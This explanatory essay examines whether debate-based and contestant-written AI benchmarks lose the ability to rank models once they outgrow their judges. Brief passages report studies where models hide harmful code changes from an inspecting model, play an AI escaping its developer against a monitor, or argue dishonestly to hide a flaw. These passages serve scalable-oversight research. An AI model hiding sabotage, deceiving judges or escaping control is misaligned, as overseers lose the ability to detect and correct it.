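Organisers can have several judges vote on each debate. If three judges each make random errors in 20% of debates, independently of each other, the majority is wrong in only 10.4%. The largest gap a direct match can show then rises from 241 points to 374. Voting doesn't help if the judges all make the same mistakes. Similarly, asking one judge several times reduces inconsistency but not bias. A panel also can't detect a difference that is too subtle for all of its members.

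Weak members can make a panel worse than its best judge. Pooling the results from all six working judges in Cao and Zhao's experiment would have given Mistral Large 108 more wins than Mistral 7B per 300 debates each, compared with 172 more when GPT-4o mini judged alone. A panel is most useful when its members are about equally good and come from different companies, so that their biases are less likely to coincide.

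Using a stronger judge is the more direct way to raise the ceiling, but the strongest available judge is usually one of the models the organisers want to rank. A model that is clearly better than every earlier one will face a weaker judge, at least until another company catches up.

People can't easily fill the gap. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than people in the 2026 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but we can no longer assume that people judge better than AI models.

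Another option is to give the judge better ways to check claims. Khan and colleagues did this for stories by verifying quotations, and they suggest that debates about mathematics might need simulators and debates about physics experimental data. Moniri and colleagues recommend a judge with access to a suitable knowledge base when all the topics come from one subject. Tools like these help the judge tell stronger debaters apart only on claims that the tools can check. They don't help the judge decide whether a true fact is relevant or whether a conclusion follows from it.

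Organisers could also test a judge's limit by having a top model debate a weakened copy of itself, such as one with less time to reason. If the judge can't tell the two apart, it probably can't separate the top model from a slightly better one. Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters were a version of this idea, but they differed in how persuasive their arguments were. A test of reasoning would need copies that reason worse but write just as well.

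Replacing the judge whenever a better one appears would raise the ceiling, but old and new scores would no longer be comparable. In Cao and Zhao's experiment, switching from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o mini would have widened the gap between the best and worst debaters from about 70 points to about 370, even though the debaters stayed the same. A reader who didn't know about the switch might conclude that the best model had improved a lot.

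The organisers can reconnect the scores by having the old and new judges both assess the same debates for a time. If the new judge multiplies every rating gap by the same factor, they can use that factor to convert the old ratings, although models that tied under the old judge will remain tied. No single factor will work if the new judge has different preferences.

The organisers could instead keep all the transcripts and have the new judge decide every old debate. This is cheaper than repeating the tournament, and it puts all the models on one scale. In Cao and Zhao's format, however, the judge also decides when a debate ends, so the new judge may extend a debate beyond its last recorded round. The organisers would then need the original debaters to continue, and companies may have withdrawn some of them.

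## Scoring by whether specific errors can be shown

A judge who compares two whole arguments has to follow both of them. Marro and colleagues propose a method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, which gives the judge a smaller task. One model claims that another model's answer contains a particular error, and the judge decides only whether the error is there. The models also write the questions, so the organisers don't need an exam or an answer key.

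The method relies on a single error being easier to check than a whole answer. Nobody may be able to check a 50-page proof from start to finish, but checking whether one step follows from the previous one requires only a small part of the text. Marro and colleagues call the evidence for such an error a witness. It could be a counterexample, a failed test or an algebra mistake, as long as a verifier can check it from a short excerpt. An answer is critique-resilient if no critic has produced an error claim that a verifier upholds within a fixed limit on effort. Critique-resilience is weaker than correctness. If the verifier never upholds a false claim, an upheld claim proves the answer wrong, but an answer without one may still contain an error that no critic has shown.

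In the invented example of models A to D, the judge couldn't see that D argued better than C, because C's mistakes were too subtle. Under these rules, D would have to point to one of those mistakes and show why it is wrong. Some errors that a reader misses in a long argument become obvious once someone points to the line. The change could let the judge tell stronger models apart, but only when the mistakes fit in an excerpt.

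### One episode

Each episode has an author, the model that writes the question and later looks for errors, and an answerer.

1. The author writes a question and its own full answer.
2. Every other model may attack them. It can claim that the author's answer is wrong, that the answer is too unclear to check, or that the question is ill-posed, for instance because it has two readings with different answers. A single upheld claim removes the question.
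3. The answerer attempts the question. If it produces no answer, the author wins.
4. The author either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or claims an error in it.
5. The two models debate the claim for up to five turns each, and either may concede early.
6. All the models outside the episode vote on the claim. If they agree unanimously, their verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides, and the organisers drop the episode if that person can't reach a verdict.

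In one case that Marro and colleagues reproduce, the question was about operators, a kind of mathematical function, and the answer used the wrong name for a measure of an operator's size. The critic pointed this out, and the answerer conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the critic's claim. The sixth, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, voted against it, although it wrote in its explanation that the critique was valid. The vote wasn't unanimous, so the claim went to a person.

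If an answer is wrong but the critic misidentifies the error, the judges must reject the critic's claim, and the answerer wins. The judges must also treat a concession as proof that the critic was right, so a model that concedes too easily could lose with a correct answer.

Every model may attack the author's answer in step 2, but only the author checks the other models' answers. A wrong answer therefore survives whenever the author misses the error, even if another model would have caught it.

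### The two scores

Each model gets one score for answering and another for writing questions and finding errors. The chance that the answerer wins is

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(*β* − *α* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *β* is the answerer's strength, *α* is the author's, and *δ* is how much harder or easier a question is than the author's usual ones. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of one of the players, and one unit equals about 174 Elo points. If *β* is 3 and *α* is 1, the answerer wins 88% of the time on a typical question by that author. On an unusually hard one, with *δ* = 1.5, it wins 62% of the time.

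Question-writing and criticism share the score *α* because the results can't separate the two skills. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy, which should lower the author's score for writing questions, or the author may have missed an error, which should lower its score for criticism. The recorded result is the same in both cases. Likewise, an author may win because its question was hard or because it spotted an error that a weaker critic would have missed. Marro and colleagues note that disagreements between critics about the same answer could partly separate the two skills, but they leave this to future work.

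They also considered giving each model a single score, but kept two because the rankings for answering and for *α* had a correlation of only 0.69. With eight models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.9.

### The experiment

Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, with four frontier models from late 2025 and four weaker ones. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields, for a total of 352 questions. Every other model was meant to answer each question, for up to 2,464 answers. The models could check and revise their own work up to five times before submitting it, and a model whose question failed could try again, up to five attempts in total.

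After this, 271 questions remained. The four frontier models had a valid question in every field, while GPT-3.5 managed only eight. In a later check, GPT-5.4, which is stronger than all eight models, graded their answers.

| Model | Valid questions (of 44) | Answers GPT-5.4 judged correct | Score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 44 | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 97.4% | 94.9% |
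| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 44.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 31.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 15.7% | 5.8% |

The 271 questions gave 1,897 episodes, and the answerers won 1,226 of them (65%). Most episodes never reached a judge, because the author accepted the answer in 1,201 of them. People had to rule on only 44 claims about answers and 17 about questions. Including trial runs and earlier attempts at questions, they ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. They all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could consult language models, so their verdicts weren't fully independent of AI.

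Marro and colleagues compared the answering scores with results on three mathematics competitions and found rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. Most of that correlation comes from the wide gap between the four frontier models and the other four. A ranking that put the frontier models first but shuffled the order within each group would have an average correlation of 0.76. The competitions also can't confirm the order at the top, because three of the four leaders scored within a point of each other on AIME 2025.

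The scores also predicted the winner correctly 92% of the time on questions left out of the calculation. Always predicting that the answerer wins would be right 65% of the time. Judging by GPT-5.4's grades, predicting that frontier models win and the others lose would be right about 82% of the time. The formula therefore captures more than the difference between frontier models and the rest, probably including which authors write easy questions.

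### How much the verifier mattered

Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn and recalculated the ratings. They call the result with weak verifiers the most striking. When GPT-3.5 adjudicated, both rankings stayed the same. The largest change under any adjudicator was equivalent to two neighbouring models swapping places in the answering ranking. Since GPT-3.5 could adjudicate for a model as strong as GPT-5.2, they infer that mathematicians will be able to adjudicate for the next generation of models.

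But people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 episodes, about 2%. The author's acceptance or a unanimous panel had settled nearly all the rest. Replacing the human adjudicators could hardly change the rankings, whatever the replacement decided. The comparison shows that the ratings rarely depend on the final adjudicator, which helps keep costs down, but it is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 adjudicates well.

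In a separate check that seems more direct, GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's verdicts on critiques, even though GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly. Marro and colleagues conclude that a verifier can recognise an error in a solution without being able to solve the problem.

But nearly all the error claims in the experiment were true. Based on the published totals, the judges and human adjudicators upheld about 593 of 618 claims about answers, so a verifier that upheld every claim without reading it would have been right 96% of the time. The accuracy statistics published for this check are also consistent with a sample that contained almost no critiques that both GPT-5.4 and the tested model rejected. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether a weak verifier can dismiss a false error claim, which would protect a strong answerer from a persuasive critic.

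False accusations were rare partly because the models had no strong incentive to make them. The models weren't trained to win, and weak answerers made many of the errors. If companies trained models to score well on such a benchmark, critics might learn to make claims that sound right to the judges, as debaters might in an ordinary debate tournament. The judges would still have less to read, and a false claim about one line of algebra is easier to expose than a misleading argument about a whole proof.

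### Where the answering score runs out

The rules seem to put a ceiling on the answering score. The strongest model answers only questions written by weaker models, which had to answer those questions themselves while every other model looked for errors. If the strongest model can solve whatever the others can solve, it wins every episode as answerer. Without the prior, its best-fitting score would then be infinite, like that of any undefeated player.

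Marro and colleagues don't draw this inference from the rules, but their appendices support it. To look for undetected mistakes, they compared surviving answers to the same question and asked GPT-5.4 whether any contradicted each other. The counts show that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had surviving answers to at least 265 of the 271 questions, including their own. The same method applied to the other two frontier models shows that the four together lost at most 29 of their 908 episodes as answerers, and that each won at least 96%.

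In GPT-5.4's grading, DeepSeek, the best of the four models, scored 2.2 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.5. With 227 questions per model, the margin of noise is about 2.7 points. The leading scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum, so the answering test was already saturated for these four models under Akhtar and colleagues' definition. More episodes might eventually separate the models, but they would still have hardly any room to improve.

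The prior can't restore the missing information. Marro and colleagues assume that answering strengths have a standard deviation of 4.48, or about 780 Elo points, which they estimated from the data. An undefeated model would gain roughly 100 points by answering twice as many questions and still winning every time. But two undefeated models that had answered the same questions would still tie.

The inference has a gap, because an author can start from the answer and write a question it couldn't otherwise solve. For example, it could multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which a far more capable model might be unable to find. Anyone can check the result, so the question would pass the gate. A weaker model could therefore sometimes beat the strongest one. But a question that only its author can answer doesn't show which of the other models is better.

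The published sample questions don't exploit this. They resemble exercises from a graduate textbook, such as finding the singular points of a curve. The models were asked for a "challenging but solvable" problem, and a stronger instruction might have produced harder questions.

A second ceiling comes from the verifiers. If a model can't check the author's answer within the budget because important steps are missing or unclear, it can make an obscurity claim, and one upheld claim removes the question. Harder questions are likely to have longer answers, which makes an obscurity claim more likely to succeed. A question whose answer no verifier could follow would never enter the benchmark, even if the question were well-posed and the answer correct. This limit didn't matter in the experiment, where every frontier model had a valid question in every field, but it would matter for models far more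 capable than their verifiers.

### Whether writing questions can separate the leaders

The strongest model can still show its lead by writing questions that the runner-up can't answer. The runner-up then loses some episodes that the leader never faces, because a model doesn't answer its own questions. This would separate them on both scores. So the method can keep distinguishing between the best models only if they write questions that are too hard for each other.

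In Marro and colleagues' experiment, frontier models rarely lost as answerers. Authors won 671 episodes, at most 29 of them against frontier models. The rest were against the four weaker models, so the question-writing scores mostly reflect which questions GPT-4o or Phi-4 couldn't handle. The scores are weak evidence of which author could challenge a frontier model.

The way organisers ask models for questions greatly affects how hard the questions are. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and solved one another's. Each model first wrote instructions for making a hard problem in a given field, then followed them, and then revised the problem to make it harder. In a test with the four strongest problem-writing models, solvers got 5.1% of the problems wrong when the problems were written in one step, 9.5% when the models wrote their own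 instructions first, and 25.0% after the final revision. Some of the saturation in Marro and colleagues' experiment may therefore have occurred because the models wrote easier questions than they could have.

Even with the extra steps, 39% of the valid problems in MathDuels were solved by every model except the one that wrote them, so they can't help rank the solvers. The rest revealed differences among the leaders. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because half of the total score was for writing problems. The other models solved only 62.9% of Gemini's problems on average, the lowest rate for any author.

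Xu and colleagues also argue that difficulty grows as stronger models join. They compared the problems of the two newest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those of the other 17. Of the newcomers' problems, 27.6% defeated at least one of the three previously best solvers, against 8.0% of the others' problems. (They put the number of newcomers' problems at 275, although two models writing 30 each would produce only 60. With 60, the difference is still too large to be chance.)

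This is the best evidence that a test written by its contestants can become harder without human help. But the comparison group includes many weak authors, so the comparison doesn't show that the newcomers wrote harder problems than the best earlier authors. One of the two newcomers, by far the best author in the tournament, may account for much of the difference. GPT-5.4 also both competed and checked the disputed answers. The protocol depends on it recognising the right answer to a problem that every solver may have failed to solve.

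A more recent experiment found that stronger solvers don't always write harder questions. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Duels*, had nine models write interactive tasks, small programs that a solver explores in a limited number of actions. Each program decides whether the solver has succeeded, so there is no judge. Three smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, took the top three places for task difficulty, ahead of the two strongest solvers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

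Claude Opus 5 failed at least once on only ten of the 90 tasks, and those three models wrote nine of the ten. Jin and colleagues say that the strongest author limits how hard such a test can be, which matches the inference from the rules of Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. They add that a stronger model brings harder tasks. Their own ranking suggests that this holds only if the new model is also better at writing tasks. A model that was better only at solving tasks would solve more of the existing ones without adding harder ones.

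Authors can learn from their opponents' attempts. In Environment Duels, each author received results and sample attempts from the other models and could then revise its tasks once. After these revisions, the average success rate fell from 84.9% to 78.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol left its tasks almost unchanged, and Claude Opus 5 changed its own less than the average author. Jin and colleagues suggest that strong models may trust their original designs too much, or may learn less because nearly all of their feedback comes from weaker solvers. If the second explanation is right, the leading model gets the least help in writing tasks that could challenge a model of its own strength.

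Scoring models on the questions they write can therefore separate leading models after their answering scores have converged, but writing questions is a different ability from answering them. In the head-to-head results of Environment Duels, which combine both roles, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came second, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 92% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75% of DeepSeek's. Someone choosing a model to solve problems might still prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the better solver across all the tasks. Marro and colleagues similarly say that their own question-writing score has meaning only inside the protocol.

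### When an error can't be shown

The method needs a subject in which wrong answers have short proofs of error. Mathematics and programming mostly qualify. Marro and colleagues warn against applying it to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis, where people may disagree about what counts as an error. They also mention mathematical claims that something exists, made without giving an example. If such a claim is false, there may be no single wrong line to point to. Many of the questions debate was meant for are of these kinds.

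Even in mathematics, an answerer might hide a flaw. In the factoring example, a dishonest debater split a false claim into two parts so that nobody could tell which part was false. A critic who must name the error can only guess, and a wrong guess loses. The critic could instead make an obscurity claim, objecting that neither part has a proof. That works if the judges agree that the missing proof matters, but it also lets critics attack correct answers that are merely hard to follow.

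Marro and colleagues support their confidence in limited verifiers with the theory of doubly-efficient debate. They also accept that people may eventually be unable to check even a single claim, and that evaluation would then need a fundamentally different approach. When this happens depends on the length and difficulty of the claims, and an experiment built on textbook-style questions can provide little evidence about the timing.

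Whether an answer counts as correct also depends on today's critics, since a better critic may find an error that they missed. Contradictions between surviving answers give an idea of how often this happens, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found only three contradictions in 1,570 comparisons between frontier models. In pairs that included GPT-3.5, it found contradictions in 14.5% to 18.3% of comparisons, so some of GPT-3.5's wins were probably undeserved. This check can't detect mistakes that both models make, and models trained on similar data are more likely to make the same mistakes.

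Organisers can look for missed errors by rerunning old questions with stronger critics. A stored answer that had passed may then fail, which changes the ratings. If the question author's own answer is found to be wrong, the question is dropped, along with every result that depended on it. A rerun with a full debate also needs the model that gave the original answer, which may no longer be available. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was already unavailable when Marro and colleagues ran a follow-up test of different prompts.

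Stronger critics make the old results more accurate without making the old questions harder. If two models both answered all 271 questions correctly, no critic could separate them, and the organisers would need an author who could write a question that only one of them can answer.

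## What debate scores have done as stronger models entered

When two strong models each win half of their debates against each other, the test may have reached its ceiling, or the models may be equally good. Their ratings look the same either way, but the record of individual debates can help distinguish the two cases if the models debated every question twice, switching sides the second time.

### Signs of saturation

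Suppose models A and B debate 100 questions in this way, and the judge can't declare a tie. Each model might win exactly half of the debates for any of these reasons:

| Why the models tie | Questions where A wins both debates | Questions where B wins both | Questions where the same side wins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge guesses | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| The easier side always wins | 0 | 0 | 100 |
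| Each model is better on half of the questions | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Suppose A is the better of two models. A judge that guesses can't detect A's advantage, and if the easier side always wins, the advantage is too small to change any result. In both cases, the test is saturated for these two models. But if each model is better on half of the questions, the debates do detect differences between them, and a single rating hides those differences.

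It also matters which side keeps winning. If Pro always wins, it may be because its positions are true. But if the format gives undecided debates to Pro, the judge may instead be failing to reach verdicts.

A narrowing gap at the top of a ranking is easier to spot, because it is visible from the ratings alone, but it can have causes other than saturation. Companies may be catching up with one another. Adding models also narrows the gaps between neighbours. If 35 models are spread over 700 points, neighbours are about 20 points apart on average, and with 70 models they would be about 10 points apart.

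Successive models from a single company make a better comparison. If each new version improved on other tests by as much as the last one did, but its lead over its predecessor in debate fell from 150 points to 20, debate would be losing its ability to separate them.

If judges can declare ties, ties between the best models should become more common as the judges lose track of the arguments. Judges should also agree with each other less often, but two judges who each toss a coin still agree half the time, and three are unanimous a quarter of the time. Closely matched models also produce ties and disagreements, so organisers need another test to show that the models differ. High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, because they may share a bias.

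The most direct sign of saturation would be debate ratings that level off while other measures of ability keep rising. Ratings that rise with ability can also mislead. Engels and colleagues found an example in a game called Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a harmful change in a program and another inspects the program. More capable models earned higher ratings for hiding these changes because they were better at writing changes that worked, not because they were better at deception. Among working changes, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection.

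Anyone can compare a published ranking with other rankings and use its earlier versions to see whether the gaps between models are narrowing. They need the results of individual debates to check how ties, judge agreement and the effect of which side a model argues vary among the top models.

### The first debate rankings

Early debate rankings were mostly designed to match people's existing opinions of the models. In Moniri and colleagues' 2024 experiments, for example, the debate rankings were close to popular rankings based on human votes.

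Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) automated more of the process in *Auto-Arena*. One model writes the questions, two others answer them and criticise each other's answers over several rounds, and a committee of models discusses the exchange and picks a winner. With 15 models, the method's results had a correlation of 0.92 with human preferences.

Such comparisons support the ranking as a whole but provide little evidence about the order of the top models. A method that reversed the order of the four best of 15 models and ranked the rest correctly would still have a rank correlation of 0.96. Human votes may also stop separating the best models, in which case they can't confirm how a debate ranks those models.

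In November 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) introduced FlagEval Debate, a competition in which models debate in several languages. The announcement, Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024), cites the limitations and biases of fixed tests and of rankings based on users' votes. It raises the questions of which model debates best and whether models' debating skills are similar to people's. Answering them would not necessarily show how the scores would behave with much stronger models.

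Cao and Zhao claimed that debate has an unlimited range, but their judge was nearly as capable as their best debaters. To look for a ceiling, organisers have to keep adding debaters much more capable than the judge and see whether the ratings continue to rise.

### Why a flat line need not be a ceiling

Engels and colleagues varied the ability of both judges and debaters by using 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B (Chatbot Arena rating 1,103) to a version of ChatGPT-4o (1,377). In each debate, two debaters took opposite sides of a question. They spoke in turn, and each could read everything the other had said. After three rounds, the judge decided which side was correct.

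The questions came from four existing sets, 20 from each. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and PrOntoQA tests logical deduction. If a question was about an article, the judge couldn't see the article.

Each model received one rating as a judge and another as a debater. On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, the main text describes both sets of ratings as mostly flat, although an appendix reports similar trends across the datasets.

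Stronger debaters didn't get higher scores, but this flat line may not indicate saturation, because the ratings come from contests between debaters and judges. Each contest pairs one judge with one debating model, which implies that the same model argued both sides. The judge wins by picking the correct side, and the debating model wins if the judge picks the wrong one.

When a model debates a copy of itself, the skill of the two sides can cancel out. Suppose having the correct answer is worth 200 rating points. Because the two sides are equally skilled, the correct side wins 76% of the time, whether the model is weak or strong. A weak model and a strong one therefore get the same rating against the judge.

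If one of these two models is 400 points stronger, it wins 97% of debates against the other when it has the correct answer and 76% when it doesn't, or 86% on average. A tournament would easily separate two models that look equally good in the contest with the judge. Engels and colleagues describe the flat line as an expected result of having the debaters oppose each other.

The result does bear on another possible ceiling. If the truth's advantage kept growing as debaters improved, the judge would be right more often and the debaters' ratings against the judge would fall. Engels and colleagues found no clear sign of this, although Khan and colleagues' judges became more accurate with stronger debaters.

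A small change could have gone unnoticed. If each of the 13 judges gave one verdict per question, a debater's rating on each set of questions depends on only 260 verdicts, so its margin of error is at least 40 points either way.

The debaters also weren't much stronger than the judges. The strongest and weakest models were 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, a gap at which the stronger one would win about 83% of votes. Engels and colleagues extended their results to a gap of 400 points and estimated that debate would produce the correct verdict 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This estimate even allows for a chain of judges, in which a weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still.

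The 400-point estimate is a straight-line extrapolation beyond the range of models tested. If it is right, a judge that far below the debaters would be almost useless for finding the correct answer, but it might still be able to rank the debaters, as the judge could in the example of models X and Y.

Engels and colleagues' Wargames is closer to a debate tournament, because two different models compete before a fixed judge. One plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and the other plays a monitor trying to stop it. Both send their plans to the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrates what happens and decides after five rounds whether the AI has escaped.

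Each pair of models played 50 games. More capable models did better as monitors but hardly any better as the escaping AI. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be because the models used similar strategies to escape. Instructing the narrator to be strict barely changed the results. The narrator may have failed to recognise better plans, or extra ability may not have helped the models produce them.

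If organisers averaged scores over both roles in such a game, only half of the results would reflect differences in ability. The difference between two models' scores would be half as large as in a game where both roles were equally informative, and detecting it would take about four times as many games. Publishing separate results for each role would reveal the problem.

### The LLM Debate Benchmark

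Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark includes much newer models. The models swap sides, and panels of three judges decide the results. In the June 2026 snapshot, 35 models had ratings between 1,088 and 1,768. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, 64 points ahead of the runner-up.

If these are ordinary Elo points, the top model would beat the bottom one in 98% of debates. But the range of scores depends partly on how weak the bottom models are, so adding an older model at the bottom would widen it without making the test better at telling the top models apart.

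Fable 5 led the runner-up by 64 points, while the average gap between neighbouring models in this ranking is 20. That lead means winning about 59% of debates against the runner-up, and confirming it would take about 110 debates between the two.

If the judges couldn't distinguish between models above the runner-up's level, Fable 5 should have tied with the runner-up. Its lead is some evidence against a ceiling at that level, provided it is larger than the margin of error. The lead doesn't show whether Fable 5 won through better reasoning or a style that the judges liked. A single snapshot also can't show whether the gaps at the top are shrinking.

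The judges agreed on 58% of all outcomes. When there was a decisive outcome, meaning a clear winner, they agreed 85% of the time, much more often than they would have by chance. At most 68% of outcomes were decisive, because 85% agreement on any larger share would have pushed the overall figure above 58%. The other outcomes, at least 32% of the total, accounted for at least three-quarters of the disagreement between judges.

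But these figures cover the whole pool, including debates between very unequal models. Judges could agree on nearly all of those and still be guessing when the two best models met. Separate figures for debates among the top ten would be a better test of saturation, especially if they also showed how often the same side won both debates.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came only eighth in the debate ranking. That seems low for its general ability, since it was the second-best solver of 18 models in Henniger and Poesia's tournament of mathematical puzzles. Saturation alone wouldn't explain this, because it would make GPT-5.5 tie with other strong models rather than fall behind them. GPT-5.5 may be better at solving problems than at arguing, or the judges may dislike its style. Small differences in rating could also move it several places.

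Fable 5's debate result fits better with other tests. The model also came second on FrontierMath Tier 4, behind a model that OpenAI released after the June snapshot. But two models are too few to judge how well debate scores track ability. A more informative test would compare the whole ranking with a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

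### Human opponents as a yardstick

Unlike relative ratings, comparisons with human debaters could show whether a whole pool of models has improved, because the humans don't get better each time a company releases a new model.

In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, debated 20 experienced human debaters in a total of 100 debates. The debates were Oxford-style, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it, and each had six turns. Five independent raters, who did not know who the debaters were, chose a winner for each debate and scored 11 aspects of it from 0 to 100.

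Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. The percentage presumably counts the raters' individual verdicts (256 of 500 for Llama), since 51.2% of 100 debates isn't a whole number.

This suggests that Llama was about as good as the people it faced, but the uncertainty is large. Raters judging the same debate see the same arguments, so their verdicts aren't independent. If the 500 verdicts contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, Llama's true win rate could be from 41% to 61%, or from about 60 rating points below the human debaters to almost 80 above them. Each person averaged only about five debates, so sixth place is a rough estimate too.

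Llama could also link newer models' ratings to human performance. Meta released it for download, so organisers can keep using it after newer models replace it. If human raters put a later model 200 points above Llama, that model is probably also about 200 points above these human debaters.

The link is less reliable with AI judges, which may rate machine-written arguments differently from people, as they did in Sternlicht and colleagues' study.

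Newer systems appear to have surpassed the human baseline. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This means that even champions don't reach the limit of what can persuade a human audience, so any ceiling on debates with human judges must be above their level. The results don't show how far above, or whether judges can still recognise better reasoning at that level. An appeal for a donation has no correct answer, and persuading more people to give money doesn't require a sounder argument.

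Human opponents also become less useful for comparing models once the models win nearly every debate. If one model beats people 95% of the time and another 97%, the second is about 92 rating points stronger. Confirming that difference would take about 740 debates against people for each model. If the models debated each other instead, about 53 debates would be enough, provided the judge could recognise the full difference.

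### Designing a test for the ceiling

None of these experiments keeps the debate format and judges the same while testing several generations of debaters much stronger than the judges. An experiment would need to do all of this to show whether debate scores stop rising.

Recent work on weak judges has used debaters that were suitably strong. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists the five pairings in what appear to be Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Debate helped the judge in three of them:

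- Claude Opus 4.5 judging Claude Opus 4.6
- Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro
- Qwen3.5-35B judging Qwen3.5-122B

Debate didn't help when Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B or when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B. These judges rarely checked the arguments, and when they did, they made basic arithmetic mistakes. With such judges, scores might reach a ceiling that better judges would remove.

Each pairing also used models from the same family. To test whether a judge can rank strong debaters, the organisers would have to have it judge debates between several of them. For example, Gemini 3 Flash could judge Gemini 3.1 Pro against Claude Opus 4.6.

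A fuller experiment might use seven debaters from successive generations. The organisers would first have each model answer the debate questions alone, to check that later models are better. Each question would need a single correct answer and no multiple-choice options. The questions would also have to be hard enough that even the best model got many wrong. Otherwise, the top models might score about the same, as the four frontier models did when answering questions in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking.

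All debates would have the same number of rounds, so the judge couldn't affect the transcript by ending a debate early. Several judges of different abilities could then assess the same debates.

It takes more debates to rule out a meaningful difference than to find a large one. With about 375 debates, the organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 50 points. If two models tied, it would take about 1,150 debates to conclude that they were probably less than 20 points apart. Comparing each of the seven models with the next that precisely would require about 7,000 debates. Cao and Zhao's main tournament had 5,500, so the experiment wouldn't be impractically large. The organisers should also include some debates between more distant models, in case the gaps between neighbouring models don't add up to the gaps between distant ones.

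Using several judges would help identify the cause of any ceiling. If the judges are the limit, ratings should level off at a lower debater ability with a weak judge than with a stronger one. If the correct answer has started to win regardless of who defends it, ratings should level off with all the capable judges, and Pro should win nearly every debate. The test needs several debaters above the suspected ceiling, because one model's disappointing rating could be due to other weaknesses.

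If ratings keep rising, the organisers would need to check whether the increase reflects better reasoning. They could insert a known error into one side's opening argument and record whether the opponent points it out. Judges would then assess two versions of the debate, one where the opponent explains the error and one where it makes an equally fluent but irrelevant objection. If judges no longer favour the opponent more for explaining the error than for the irrelevant objection, higher ratings aren't evidence of better reasoning.
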